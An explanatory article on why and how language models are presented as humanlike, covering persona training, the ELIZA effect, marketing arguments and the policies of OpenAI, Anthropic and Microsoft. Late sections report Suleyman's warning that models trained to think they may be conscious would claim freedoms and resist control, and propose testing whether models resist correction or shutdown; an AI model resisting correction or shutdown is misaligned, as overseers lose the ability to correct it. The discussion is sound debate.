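# Humanlike marketing and design of language models, and whether commercial deployment needs it

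## What a language model is and what it means to present one as humanlike

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and companies also build these models into companion apps, office software and automated agents. Developers usually give these products a name and a conversational manner, let them produce text in the first person, and describe them with verbs normally used for people, such as "think", "understand" and "work". Whether language models need this treatment to sell depends on what "need" means, which product is for sale, and how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

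### From text prediction to an assistant

In the first stage of training, developers run the program over a very large collection of books, web pages, code and forum discussions. They adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it assigns a high probability to the word (or piece of a word) that comes next. The result is a base model. To generate text, software picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of further questions, because web pages contain both.

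Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, includes a short story that a base model completed. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, but David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. A plausible completion has to fit what each character wants and knows. The paper uses "persona" for any character whose text a model can produce in this way, whether a real person, a fictional one or a robot from a film.

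A developer can turn a language model into a chatbot by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", putting the request in the user's part, and having the model continue the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues mention an early version of this method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the request. The samples made a helpful answer the most likely continuation without changing the model.

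Post-training makes this behaviour dependable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, divides it into two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations by human writers, and later systems often use millions, some of them machine-written. In the second, training on preference data, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model towards the kind they chose. This changes tone as well as content, so if raters pick the friendlier of two correct answers, the model's later output becomes friendlier. The result is an assistant persona, a character with a name and a steady way of speaking.

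Much of the chatbot's habit of speaking in the first person as an AI comes from this second stage. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sampled 42,500 continuations from a small base model, Pythia-410M, and found that only 62 (0.15 percent) contained a first-person statement by an AI. Third-person phrases such as "the chatbot replied" were far more common. Post-training raised the ratio of first-person to third-person phrases about thirtyfold. Larger base models may behave differently.

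A language model can still play other characters after post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three openly available models to act as 275 different roles and recorded the models' internal activity for each. That activity differed most along a scale from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants. A base model showed nearly the same pattern, so the assistant seems to be built from human professional types already in the training text. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end, the model took on other identities more readily. They conclude that post-training ties a model to its persona only loosely.

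People who talk about "Claude" might mean the model, which computes probabilities, or the character in the text it produces. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the character, much as a reader does with David and Linda, but are more doubtful about attributing them to the model. A slogan about what Claude thinks doesn't make clear whether it refers to the model or the character.

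### Anthropomorphism and the ELIZA effect

Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from anthropomorphic design, in which a product's maker deliberately adds cues such as names, voices, emotional language and the use of "I". Humanlike presentation is any choice by a developer or seller that invites anthropomorphism. It is somewhat broader than anthropomorphic design because it also includes advertising copy and job titles.

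The standard example is much older than language models. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations by rearranging the user's words. ELIZA scanned a sentence for keywords, split it according to a template attached to the keyword, and put the pieces into a stock phrase. For example, "It seems that you hate me" matched a template built around "you" and "me", so the program dropped the opening, kept "hate", and printed "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on".

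Weizenbaum's best-known script cast ELIZA as a psychotherapist because, he explained, the program did not need to know anything to play that role. A psychiatrist who hears about a long boat ride can say "Tell me about boats", and the patient will assume the request has a purpose. He wrote that the script worked best when someone first told users to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. He argued that users themselves supplied the understanding they perceived in the program.

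Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, in a passage that Bilofsky (1981) reprinted in *ELIZA Conversation Writing Language* with a home-computer version of the program. Berry and Ciston (2024), who study the program's archives, quote Weizenbaum's 1967 account of his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a machine, but asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences. They also quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's definition of the ELIZA effect as a readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer has strung together.

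These are anecdotes, without counts or a comparison group, and Berry and Ciston found signs in the archive that Weizenbaum had tidied up his famous sample conversation before publishing it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports tests in which interrogators tried to tell a machine from a human witness. ELIZA passed for the human 23 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent that guessing would produce, so most people today can tell that ELIZA is a machine. But the secretary also knew it was a program. Believing that a program is a person is separate from responding to it as though it understood, and a label stating "this is an AI" addresses only the mistaken belief.

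### Where humanlike presentation enters

A seller can make a product humanlike through its wording, design, trained manner or role. For example, a tool might receive a scanned invoice and return a summary of the supplier, amount, due date and any mismatch with the order. The model and its accuracy are the same in every row below.

| Place | Plain version | Humanlike version |
|---|---|---|
| Words used about it | "Extracts key fields from invoices" | "Reads and understands your invoices" |
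| Product design | A "Summarise" button and a box with four fields | A chat window with a name, "Nora", a voice, and a typing pause before each answer |
| Trained manner | "Total exceeds the order by €200." | "I noticed the total is €200 over, so I'd be a little careful with this one!" |
| Assigned role | A function in the accounting package | "Nora, your new accounts payable clerk" |

Different people control these choices. Marketing staff write the words, though journalists and users repeat them. Designers choose the name, voice and pauses. The manner comes largely from whoever post-trained the model, so a small firm that builds an invoice tool on another company's model starts with that company's persona and has to suppress it to get plain sentences. The seller, or sometimes the customer, decides the role. A firm can also combine these choices in different ways, such as selling "Nora the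 clerk" as a product that outputs only four fields, so an experiment on first-person pronouns is little evidence about job titles.

The trained manner is the hardest of these to define. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, read 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection of chats, added responses to prompts designed to draw out humanlike language, and sorted what they found into seventeen behaviours. Some examples are obvious, such as "Glad you enjoyed it!" It is easier to miss "I apologize for the confusion", or a disclaimer that opens "As an AI language model, I", which counts because it refers to a self. The coders describe their reading as generous, and a stricter one would find less humanlike language.

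Developers did not plan all of this humanlike language. According to Marks and colleagues, Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy at finishing a difficult task, although the researchers know of nothing in post-training that would directly reward this. One Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Where such language is a by-product of training on human text, the developer decides whether to leave it in.

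Developers can also make a model's manner more humanlike with an instruction. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports that GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 passed in both groups of participants when prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, but did not pass reliably without that prompt.

A language model can also sound human without behaving like people. Post-training, the stage that produces the friendly first-person assistant, makes models slightly worse at predicting what people will do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well various models predicted each person's responses. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effect was small (about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow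 instructions), but within one model family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

### What the presentation claims

"Nora, your new accounts payable clerk, understands every invoice" contains three claims. The capability claim is that the tool does the task, getting the amount and the date right. The mind claim is that something in it understands, cares or has experiences. The role claim is that it fills the position of a human clerk, who also calls the supplier about a strange charge, remembers last year's dispute, and answers for mistakes.

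Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A tool may extract every field correctly without having a mind, and still leave most of the clerk's job undone. A ticket machine fills much of a ticket seller's role, though nobody credits it with understanding. A dog has a mind but can't process invoices. Buyers can test the capability claim on a hundred of their own invoices, and the role claim by checking whether they still need the clerk after six months. The mind claim has no comparable test, so it is the easiest of the three to suggest and the hardest to refute.

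Freire and colleagues warn against inferring a system's underlying capacities from its observed performance. They cite research on how people perceive minds, which separates agency (planning, self-control, communication) from experience (pain, pleasure, consciousness), and note that crediting a system with one does not imply the other. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) distinguishes more finely between seeming humanlike, claiming agency and claiming selfhood. A chatbot that does all three belongs at the framework's highest level. A chatbot can drop to the lowest level if it corrects users who take it for more than a machine, even though it still communicates in human language.

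Sellers can also give a program a role while denying that it fills that role. In his 1981 manual, Bilofsky recommended ELIZA as a good way to show off a computer to friends. He supplied the psychiatrist script, along with a notice that the program was not a "computer psychiatrist" and offered no treatment.

### What "needed" can mean, and for which products

People who call humanlike presentation necessary may have any of three things in mind.

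One possible reason for humanlike design is technical need, meaning that developers cannot make the model usable without it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of research by Marks and colleagues, comes close to this position. The company writes that humanlike behaviour appears to be the default result of training, and that it would not know how to build an assistant that lacked it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such an assistant, but the claim is plausible given how readily base models produce human characters. But *HumT DumT* (2025) presents a measure of humanlike tone and a training method that reduces it while preserving the model's performance. The two positions are compatible if the humanlike character is hard to remove but its chatty tone is easier to reduce. Technical need could justify only the model's humanlike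 manner, since nothing about training requires a company to add a typing pause or a job title.

Commercial need means that the product would not sell without humanlike presentation, or would sell so little that nobody would offer it. Competitive need is weaker. Customers would buy a plain product if nothing else were available, but a firm that sold one would lose them to rivals with humanlike products. Suppose two firms sell equally good plain invoice tools to 50 customers each. One firm then presents its tool as a clerk named Nora and takes 10 customers from the other. The total is still 100, so there was no commercial need for Nora, but the second firm now has a strong reason to add a persona too. A rule banning such personas at both firms would barely reduce the industry's sales in this example, whereas under commercial need the same rule would shrink or close the market.

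Whether commercial deployment needs humanlike presentation may well depend on which of four markets a product is in. Companion apps sell a continuing relationship with an artificial character, so some humanlike presentation is close to being the product itself. General chatbots such as ChatGPT sell help with almost anything, through conversation. Workplace agents carry out series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, and the person who approves the purchase is often not the one who uses them. Some vendors market these agents as "AI employees". Models built into other software sort emails, fill in forms or summarise invoices when the user presses an ordinary button, and the user may never see a persona.

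The distinction between companion apps and general chatbots is the least clear of these. *CompanionSim* (2026) notes that many users have come to view general-purpose chatbots as companions, regardless of what the developer intended to sell.

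## The arguments over whether selling language models requires humanlike presentation

Computer scientists argued about humanlike software long before anyone sold a language model. Ben Shneiderman, who headed a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, who led a software agents group at the MIT Media Lab, debated at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), their published exchange, separates three things that ChatGPT later combined: handing a task over to software, addressing it in ordinary language, and giving it a character.

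### Tools, agents and talking bank machines

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces that let users point at visible objects, see the result almost at once, and undo it. His example was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users dragged a slider for length and clicked buttons for categories such as drama until few enough dots remained to read the titles. He argued that people who can predict what a program will do feel in control of it and accept responsibility for the result.

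Maes wanted software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act without waiting for a command. Her group's agent Letizia tracked which web pages a person read and searched ahead through the links for similar ones. Another, Kasbah, negotiated over second-hand books and CDs within price limits the owner set. Maes thought the web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out with sliders, and that its new users had little training. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still want someone else to fix it.

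Shneiderman and Maes disagreed much less about human likeness. Shneiderman quoted an earlier text in which Maes predicted that agents would appear on screen as living entities with facial expressions. Maes replied that the passage concerned separate research on synthetic characters. She said that most software agents had no character and didn't even use natural language, and that the most successful ones so far were nearly invisible. Firefly, a recommendation service from a company she had co-founded, did not use the word "agent" on its website, although the company had previously been named Agents, Inc. Maes was a leading advocate of delegating work to software, but she saw no need to make that software humanlike. Horvitz, responding to the debate, likewise proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation.

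Shneiderman's case against humanlike characters rested partly on products that had failed. His *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* lists unsuccessful humanlike designs, including bank terminals, teaching programs, talking cars and postal stations. He told Forbes that a talking machine may seem cute the first time but is just an annoying distraction the second.

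Microsoft Bob, a 1995 program for home computers with cartoon characters as onscreen partners, failed even though it had untrained users, expert advice and a rich seller. According to Winograd, in *Profile 7. Microsoft Bob*, Microsoft aimed it at novices who were reputed to fear computers. Technologizer's *The Bob Chronicles* (2010) reports that Microsoft hired as consultants two Stanford professors, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, whose research showed that people attribute humanlike qualities to machines. Nass complained in the Los Angeles Times (1995) that a menu system "just sits there", and that a person who did the same in conversation would eventually get punched.

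These cases are weaker evidence about chatbots than they first appear. A bank machine performs only a few operations, so buttons are quicker than a chatty teller, but people ask ChatGPT for too many different things to give each one a button. Bob's characters couldn't hold an open conversation, and buyers may have rejected the poor help more than the cartoons. Shneiderman also didn't report how many products without characters failed in the same years, so his list can't show that characters made failure more likely.

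He also considered natural-language interaction a failure, because commercial products such as Lotus HAL, which let people query a spreadsheet in English, had disappeared. That judgement now looks wrong. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025. Conversation evidently became a good interface once software could handle what people typed. Characters may have benefited from the same change, but ChatGPT's success doesn't show whether they did, because it offered useful answers, conversation and a first-person persona all at once. The 1990s record probably applies best to narrow, repetitive jobs such as reading invoices, where a button is enough and any charm would have to last through constant use.

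Shneiderman has kept to his position. In 2023, according to a New York Times article excerpted by FlowingData, he objected when ChatGPT apologised and said it could not help with a request. He suggested it say instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. His version is still a conversational reply, but it has no "I" and it names the company responsible.

### Why a seller might need it

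Most people can't program and won't read a manual, but nearly everyone can hold a conversation. The argument from ease of use is that a product for everyone should therefore converse, and that a product that converses will seem human. Critics accept much of this. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a report by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, describes control through ordinary language as tremendously promising and accepts that it inherently invites anthropomorphism. Ghosh and colleagues agree that conversation helps some people with disabilities, language learners, and people who struggle with conventional interfaces.

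Ease of use is a reason to give a language model a conversational interface, but not to give it a name or have it express feelings. A person can type a request in ordinary words and receive a table, a corrected paragraph or a reply like the one Shneiderman drafted, without the system having a persona. The case for a persona would fail if novices did as well with a conversational system that had none, and the case for conversation would also fail if they did as well with forms and buttons.

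Another argument is that sellers have no real choice, because people respond socially to fluent language whatever its source and so will anthropomorphise a language model whatever the seller does. Public Citizen describes an experiment, reported in 2000, in which participants used a computer and then evaluated it. Those who typed their evaluation on the same computer were more positive than those who used another computer or paper, as if to spare its feelings, though they firmly denied believing that computers have feelings. An audience member at the 1997 debate argued that nobody can stop users from anthropomorphising a computer once it talks, so a speech interface has to follow the principles of human communication.

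This shows at most that some anthropomorphism will remain in any chatbot, which is a poor reason to add more. If users attribute human qualities to a chatbot on their own, as Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users did, a seller gains little from a typing pause or a cheerful name. The premise would also be wrong if the seller's choices strongly affected those attributions. Public Citizen believes these choices matter, and lists features that companies could remove, including first-person pronouns, "um" and "uh", personal opinions and invented anecdotes. It points out that companies already pay to suppress abusive output, so they could also pay to suppress misleading human qualities.

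The business motive is clearest in the argument that humanlike cues build trust. These cues make a product more likeable and seemingly easier to use, so people trust it and keep using it, which brings in money. Public Citizen assembled market research for each step. In a 2014 study, people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had humanlike features such as a voice, although the voice did not improve its driving. A 2020 study of assistants such as Alexa and Siri found that humanlike features made people enjoy them more, which made everyday use more likely. Longer use also produces data and advertising opportunities. Character.AI, which offers conversations with artificial characters, boasted of visits lasting at least 29 minutes, and Snapchat said it would use messages to its chatbot to refine its advertising.

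Public Citizen's report explains persuasively why companies want humanlike products, but it was published less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and most of the research it cites predates large language models. Public Citizen also says that nothing makes such design necessary, which is consistent with its account of the motive, since a feature can raise revenue without being indispensable. To prove that warmth is necessary, a seller would have to show that sales without it would be too low to sustain the product. If a company removed the warmth for half its users and saw no drop in return visits or subscriptions, even the claim that warmth raises revenue would be in doubt.

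Trust may also benefit the buyer less than the seller. Peter, Riemer and West describe both benefits and dangers of humanlike behaviour in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which Karami and colleagues summarise. The benefits include rapport, comfort and lower barriers to use, while the dangers include mistaking it for real understanding, disclosing sensitive information and becoming dependent. Often the same behaviour is both a benefit and a danger. For example, someone who confides in a chatbot because it seems to care is an engaged customer, but is also giving private information to a company.

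Public Citizen asks what a humanlike feature contributes to the task. Spoken directions from a satellite navigation device are humanlike, but they are useful and mislead hardly anyone. The group considers a feature high-risk when it adds little usefulness and can make users believe the system has qualities it lacks. Usefulness may also explain why drivers accept spoken directions, which let them watch the road, even though talking cars were on Shneiderman's list of failures.

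The argument from competition is that a firm selling a plain product loses customers to rivals whose products are equally good but humanlike, as in the example of the two invoice tools. To see when a persona is worth its cost, suppose two firms each earn *R*, a persona costs *c*, and a firm takes a share *s* of its rival's revenue if it alone adds one.

| | Rival stays plain | Rival adds a persona |
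|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays plain** | *R* | *R* − *sR* |
| **Firm adds a persona** | *R* + *sR* − *c* | *R* − *c* |

Whenever *sR* is larger than *c*, a firm earns more by adding a persona, whether or not its rival adds one. But if both add one, each earns *c* less than if neither had. The firms then need personas to compete with each other but not to sell language models, and a rule barring both from using them would leave both better off. The result changes if personas also attract people who would otherwise buy nothing, because total revenue then grows.

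Microsoft's 2023 plans for its Bing search engine were partly of this kind. Public Citizen cites a Reuters report that the company expected making responses more human to bring in more users and therefore more advertisers. Each percentage point of search advertising revenue won from Google was worth an estimated $2 billion. Most of that money would have moved from one company to another. But the argument depends on products being otherwise similar, and a much more accurate tool might sell without humanlike presentation. If a plain product held its share against equally good humanlike rivals, that would be direct evidence against the argument.

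### Why a seller might not

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the chatbot is one AI design among many. AI was useful without conversation before ChatGPT. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein structures. Companies known for chatbots now sell other kinds of interface too. Chat therefore dominates because developers and investors chose it, and they could choose differently.

They suggest that users could work with sliders, interactive simulations, rule editors or structured queries, and see how changing the input affects the output. Ordinary language would be a supplement. Developers could also build models into existing software as separate components with defined inputs and outputs, which customers could inspect or replace. Where chat remains, the system could offer several answers to a debatable question. Two existing products partly follow this approach. Google's NotebookLM is organised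 around documents that the user uploads, and its answers cite them. Anthropic's Claude Design lets users edit a generated canvas directly.

AlphaFold is not a language model, and its users are mostly scientists, so it reveals little about what the general public would buy. NotebookLM and Claude Design are better examples because they show that a language model can work outside an ordinary chat window. However, Ghosh and colleagues give no sales figures for either, and both products come from companies with famous chatbots. Claude Design also carries the assistant's name. If customers repeatedly abandoned such tools for a chat version of the same model, the commercial case for alternatives would be much weaker. Ghosh and colleagues object to chat as the universal interface but accept it as one option. They disclose that they used Claude and Gemini for conversational brainstorming, which would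 be hard to do with sliders.

Replacing the chat window would not by itself remove humanlike descriptions of AI, which Placani (2024) criticizes in *Anthropomorphism in AI*. Placani uses "hype" to mean misrepresenting and inflating what AI can do, and argues that anthropomorphism is part of hype because crediting a system with human traits it lacks inflates its abilities. Placani's examples include a researcher's vacuum-cleaning robot with four supposed emotions (joy, desperation, fatigue and sadness) and a New York Times article that described the game-playing program AlphaZero as wise.

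Placani also classes anthropomorphism as a fallacy, either a factual error or an inference without enough evidence, such as concluding that a robot is friendly because it waved. The resulting judgement may be correct even though the reasoning is bad. A firm that trusts an invoice tool because it "understands" invoices does not yet know whether the tool is accurate.

Not every example fits the argument. Placani cites a study in which health professionals compared answers to 195 patient questions and rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers and less than 5 percent of physicians' answers as empathetic. Placani treats this as attributing empathy to a chatbot, but the professionals were rating answers, and a person can find a condolence card empathetic without thinking that the card feels anything. The broader argument would also be weaker if buyers read "understands your invoices" as a figure of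 speech and expected no more than from "extracts key fields", or if the systems had the traits attributed to them.

If Placani is right, a seller who stops using humanlike language gives up only exaggeration. That is an ethical reason to stop, but exaggeration can sell products, so stopping could still reduce sales.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, explain how the exaggeration can survive criticism. Polysemy is when a word has several related meanings. In their account, it becomes strategic when a technical word also has an everyday meaning that impresses outsiders, and the speaker can retreat to the technical meaning when challenged. They call this practice "glosslighting". The misunderstanding must be foreseeable, but the speaker need not intend to deceive.

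"Reasoning" is one of their examples. In an influential paper, Wei and colleagues used "chain of thought" for the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. They left open whether the model was actually reasoning, but the paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning". Similarly, Google describes AI "agents" as showing reasoning, planning and memory, with some autonomy to make decisions. LaCroix and colleagues describe the usual mechanism as a loop in which a program has the model generate text, checks that text for instructions, calls other software, stores the result and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

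The examples show that these words have both technical and everyday meanings, but not that the everyday meanings help sell products. Sciences regularly borrow common words, and LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge that "agent" has a long technical history. "Reasoning" also marks a real difference between products, since models that write out intermediate steps do better on many hard problems, and a customer might pay for that improvement whatever it was called. The continued use of such words does not prove that they increase sales, either. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that humanlike talk helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation, which would be a reason to keep it even if customers were indifferent.

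The best evidence in *Strategic Polysemy* that ambiguity has commercial value comes from research by Tully and colleagues, who found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. They warned that demystifying AI might reduce its appeal, and suggested that companies might benefit from marketing to consumers who know less about it. This favors the view that selling language models requires humanlike presentation, because it suggests that some demand depends on mystery. But the research compared people with different amounts of knowledge, and changing how a product is described may affect demand much less than teaching people about AI would.

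In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then believed the names. He advised them to use a meaningless label such as G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part implemented understanding. A seller could adapt this idea into a more direct test by offering one product under two descriptions, "an agent that reasons about your accounts" and "a program that checks your accounts in several steps", and comparing how many customers buy and renew under each.

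## How developers describe and design their models

"GPT" stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a label almost as plain as McDermott's G0034. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI replaced "the assistant" with "GPT" in the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. Few customers read that document. The product they use is still called ChatGPT, and its replies still contain "I".

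### Names, voices and the first person

Other sellers chose more suggestive names. Anthropic gave its model a person's name, Claude, and Microsoft named Copilot after a job. Google named Gemini after a constellation, and Luka called its companion app Replika, which suggests a copy of someone. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the technology researcher Nanna Inie, who both want plainer language about AI, complain that a writer must either use "Claude" or resort to a phrase like "Anthropic's conversation simulator".

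All five companies' chatbots use the first person and offer spoken conversation. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, part of its guidance for product designers, tells them not to suggest that an AI has emotions, consciousness or social bonds, and limits when the AI may use the first person. The stated reason is that a misjudged tone can make people trust a product too much or misunderstand what it can do.

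The rule allows other humanlike choices. In 2025 Microsoft gave Copilot's voice mode an optional cartoon face named Mico. Microsoft AI uses a menu on the web page for its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* to advertise MAI-Thinking-1, with "competitive reasoning", and MAI-Voice-2, with "expressive" speech. The menu also lists MAI-Transcribe-2, which is named for its function and advertised as producing accurate transcripts from noisy audio. Microsoft evidently thinks it can sell a transcription model without describing it as a thinker, though transcription is a narrow task.

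### OpenAI's attempt at warmth without a self

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that people were increasingly telling the company that talking to ChatGPT felt like talking to "someone" (Jang, 2025). Jang distinguished whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to its user. Jang did not think science could settle whether a model is conscious without clear, falsifiable tests. Social scientists can study how conscious it seems, and OpenAI prioritised that question because it directly affects people.

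According to Jang, how "alive" a model feels depends a lot on which examples OpenAI reinforces in post-training, what tone it prefers and what boundaries it sets. Jang says a company could shape a model to pass virtually any test of consciousness, but OpenAI didn't want to release such a model. A company that trains a chatbot can apparently do a good deal to strengthen or weaken the impression that it is alive. This counts against the argument that sellers have no real choice because people anthropomorphise anything fluent, though people do anthropomorphise machines to some extent anyway, as Jang did when waving goodbye to a driverless taxi.

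OpenAI chose a default personality that was warm, thoughtful and helpful but did not seek emotional bonds. Jang accepted words like "think" and "remember" because they help less technical people more than precise terms such as "context window" (the amount of text a model can consider at once). Jang ruled out a fictional backstory, romantic interests, a fear of death and a drive for self-preservation because they would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion. If a user asked how it was doing, ChatGPT would probably reply "I'm doing well", because constant reminders that it has no feelings become tiresome.

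This line is hard to draw. "I'm doing well" is small talk, but taken literally it reports an inner state. Jang also admitted that ChatGPT apologised more often than OpenAI intended. Under the Model Spec of the time, ChatGPT was supposed to answer questions about its consciousness by acknowledging their complexity, mentioning the lack of an agreed definition or test, and inviting discussion, but in practice it often just answered "no".

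Jang defends familiar words on grounds of ease of use, which is a better reason for the vocabulary than for the warmth. One reader replied that people in relationships with AI were not confused about them, and asked why OpenAI would intervene if its models were only mathematical functions. Another found the idea of ChatGPT as a tool personally insulting. Two replies don't measure demand, but they show that at least some customers wanted something beyond warmth that OpenAI was withholding.

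An earlier Model Spec included instructions on manner, and OpenAI summarised the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 version drops most guidance of this kind and organises the rest around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes "care" in terms that sound more like professional diligence than friendship: attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

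In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and regrets the loss of passages that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described this as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The new text may not make ChatGPT much plainer, because training on preference data rewards friendliness wherever raters favour it, regardless of what the Spec omits. Constantin also notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

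### Claude's constitution and model welfare

Anthropic describes its model in much more human terms. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and which it also uses in training. The document is written mainly for Claude and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because Claude was built from human text, and it thinks some humanlike qualities may be worth encouraging. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the company's hope that Claude will be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" with sound judgement in real decisions.

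Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Neither approach to training a model determines how a company sells it. Anthropic could train Claude on a document about wisdom and still advertise it as a program that drafts contracts.

The constitution also raises the possibility that Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, such as a dog. Anthropic is unsure, but considers the possibility serious enough to justify caution. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the company as wanting neither to overstate the likelihood nor to dismiss it. Anthropic also explains that calling Claude "it" is not meant as a judgment about Claude's nature.

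Anthropic calls its work on this possibility "model welfare". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, unlike other laboratories, had an internal team examining whether advanced AI systems could be conscious, and called its public stance unusual for a technology company. Anthropic also promises to "interview" models (the scare quotes are the article's) before it retires them and to record any preferences they express about future releases, according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*. A retiring model will produce answers whether or not anything is at stake for it, so the interviews can't show that its preferences matter. Anthropic argues that they are justified under uncertainty because listening takes little effort and ignoring a real interest might be a serious wrong.

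### Suleyman's case against seemingly conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, instead wants companies to build AI that doesn't seem conscious. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) called the debate over whether AI can be conscious a distraction, because the illusion of consciousness matters more in the near term. He argued that people who believed in the illusion strongly enough would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. His remedy is AI that only ever presents itself as AI and "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It would not claim to suffer, to feel guilt or jealousy, or to want an independent life.

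IBM reports that Suleyman also wants developers to remove phrases such as "I think" and "I feel". Suleyman's *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* calls for shared norms and national laws on how models present themselves, and for a clear rule that AI agents have no legal personality and take no part in elections. He expects a product without markers of consciousness to remain fully useful. This implies that humanlike presentation is commercially optional, at least beyond ordinary conversation, although a useful product won't necessarily sell.

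By September 2026 his argument had changed. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) states that AIs are not conscious and calls them "internally hollow". He quotes Anthropic's constitution, which says that questions about Claude's moral status, welfare and consciousness "remain deeply uncertain", and Anthropic's statement that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. He argues that Anthropic is in effect teaching Claude that it may be conscious. He warns that a system trained this way would act as though it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people might be unable to control it once it was more capable than all of humanity.

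Suleyman is right about what a model learns from the text. If a user asks Claude whether it is conscious and gets an uncertain answer, the answer is mostly evidence of how Anthropic trained it, and the same is true of ChatGPT's "no" and its training. Suleyman also predicts that such training makes a model harder to control. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and comparing how often each resists correction or shutdown. Suleyman himself has trouble avoiding human terms, since he warns about something that "believes it may be conscious" after calling AIs hollow.

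Microsoft has put parts of this position into its rules. An older version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* barred customers from building erotic, romantic or companionship chatbots with the company's OpenAI models. In September 2026 Microsoft AI released a draft code for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under meaningful human control and to guide Microsoft's models from 2027.

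### Google, Replika and the gap between rules and outputs

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat claimed to have feelings, writing in one reply, "I have my own personality and emotions". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on 50 articles, posts and videos about humanlike or harmful output, 15 of which concern Bing Chat.

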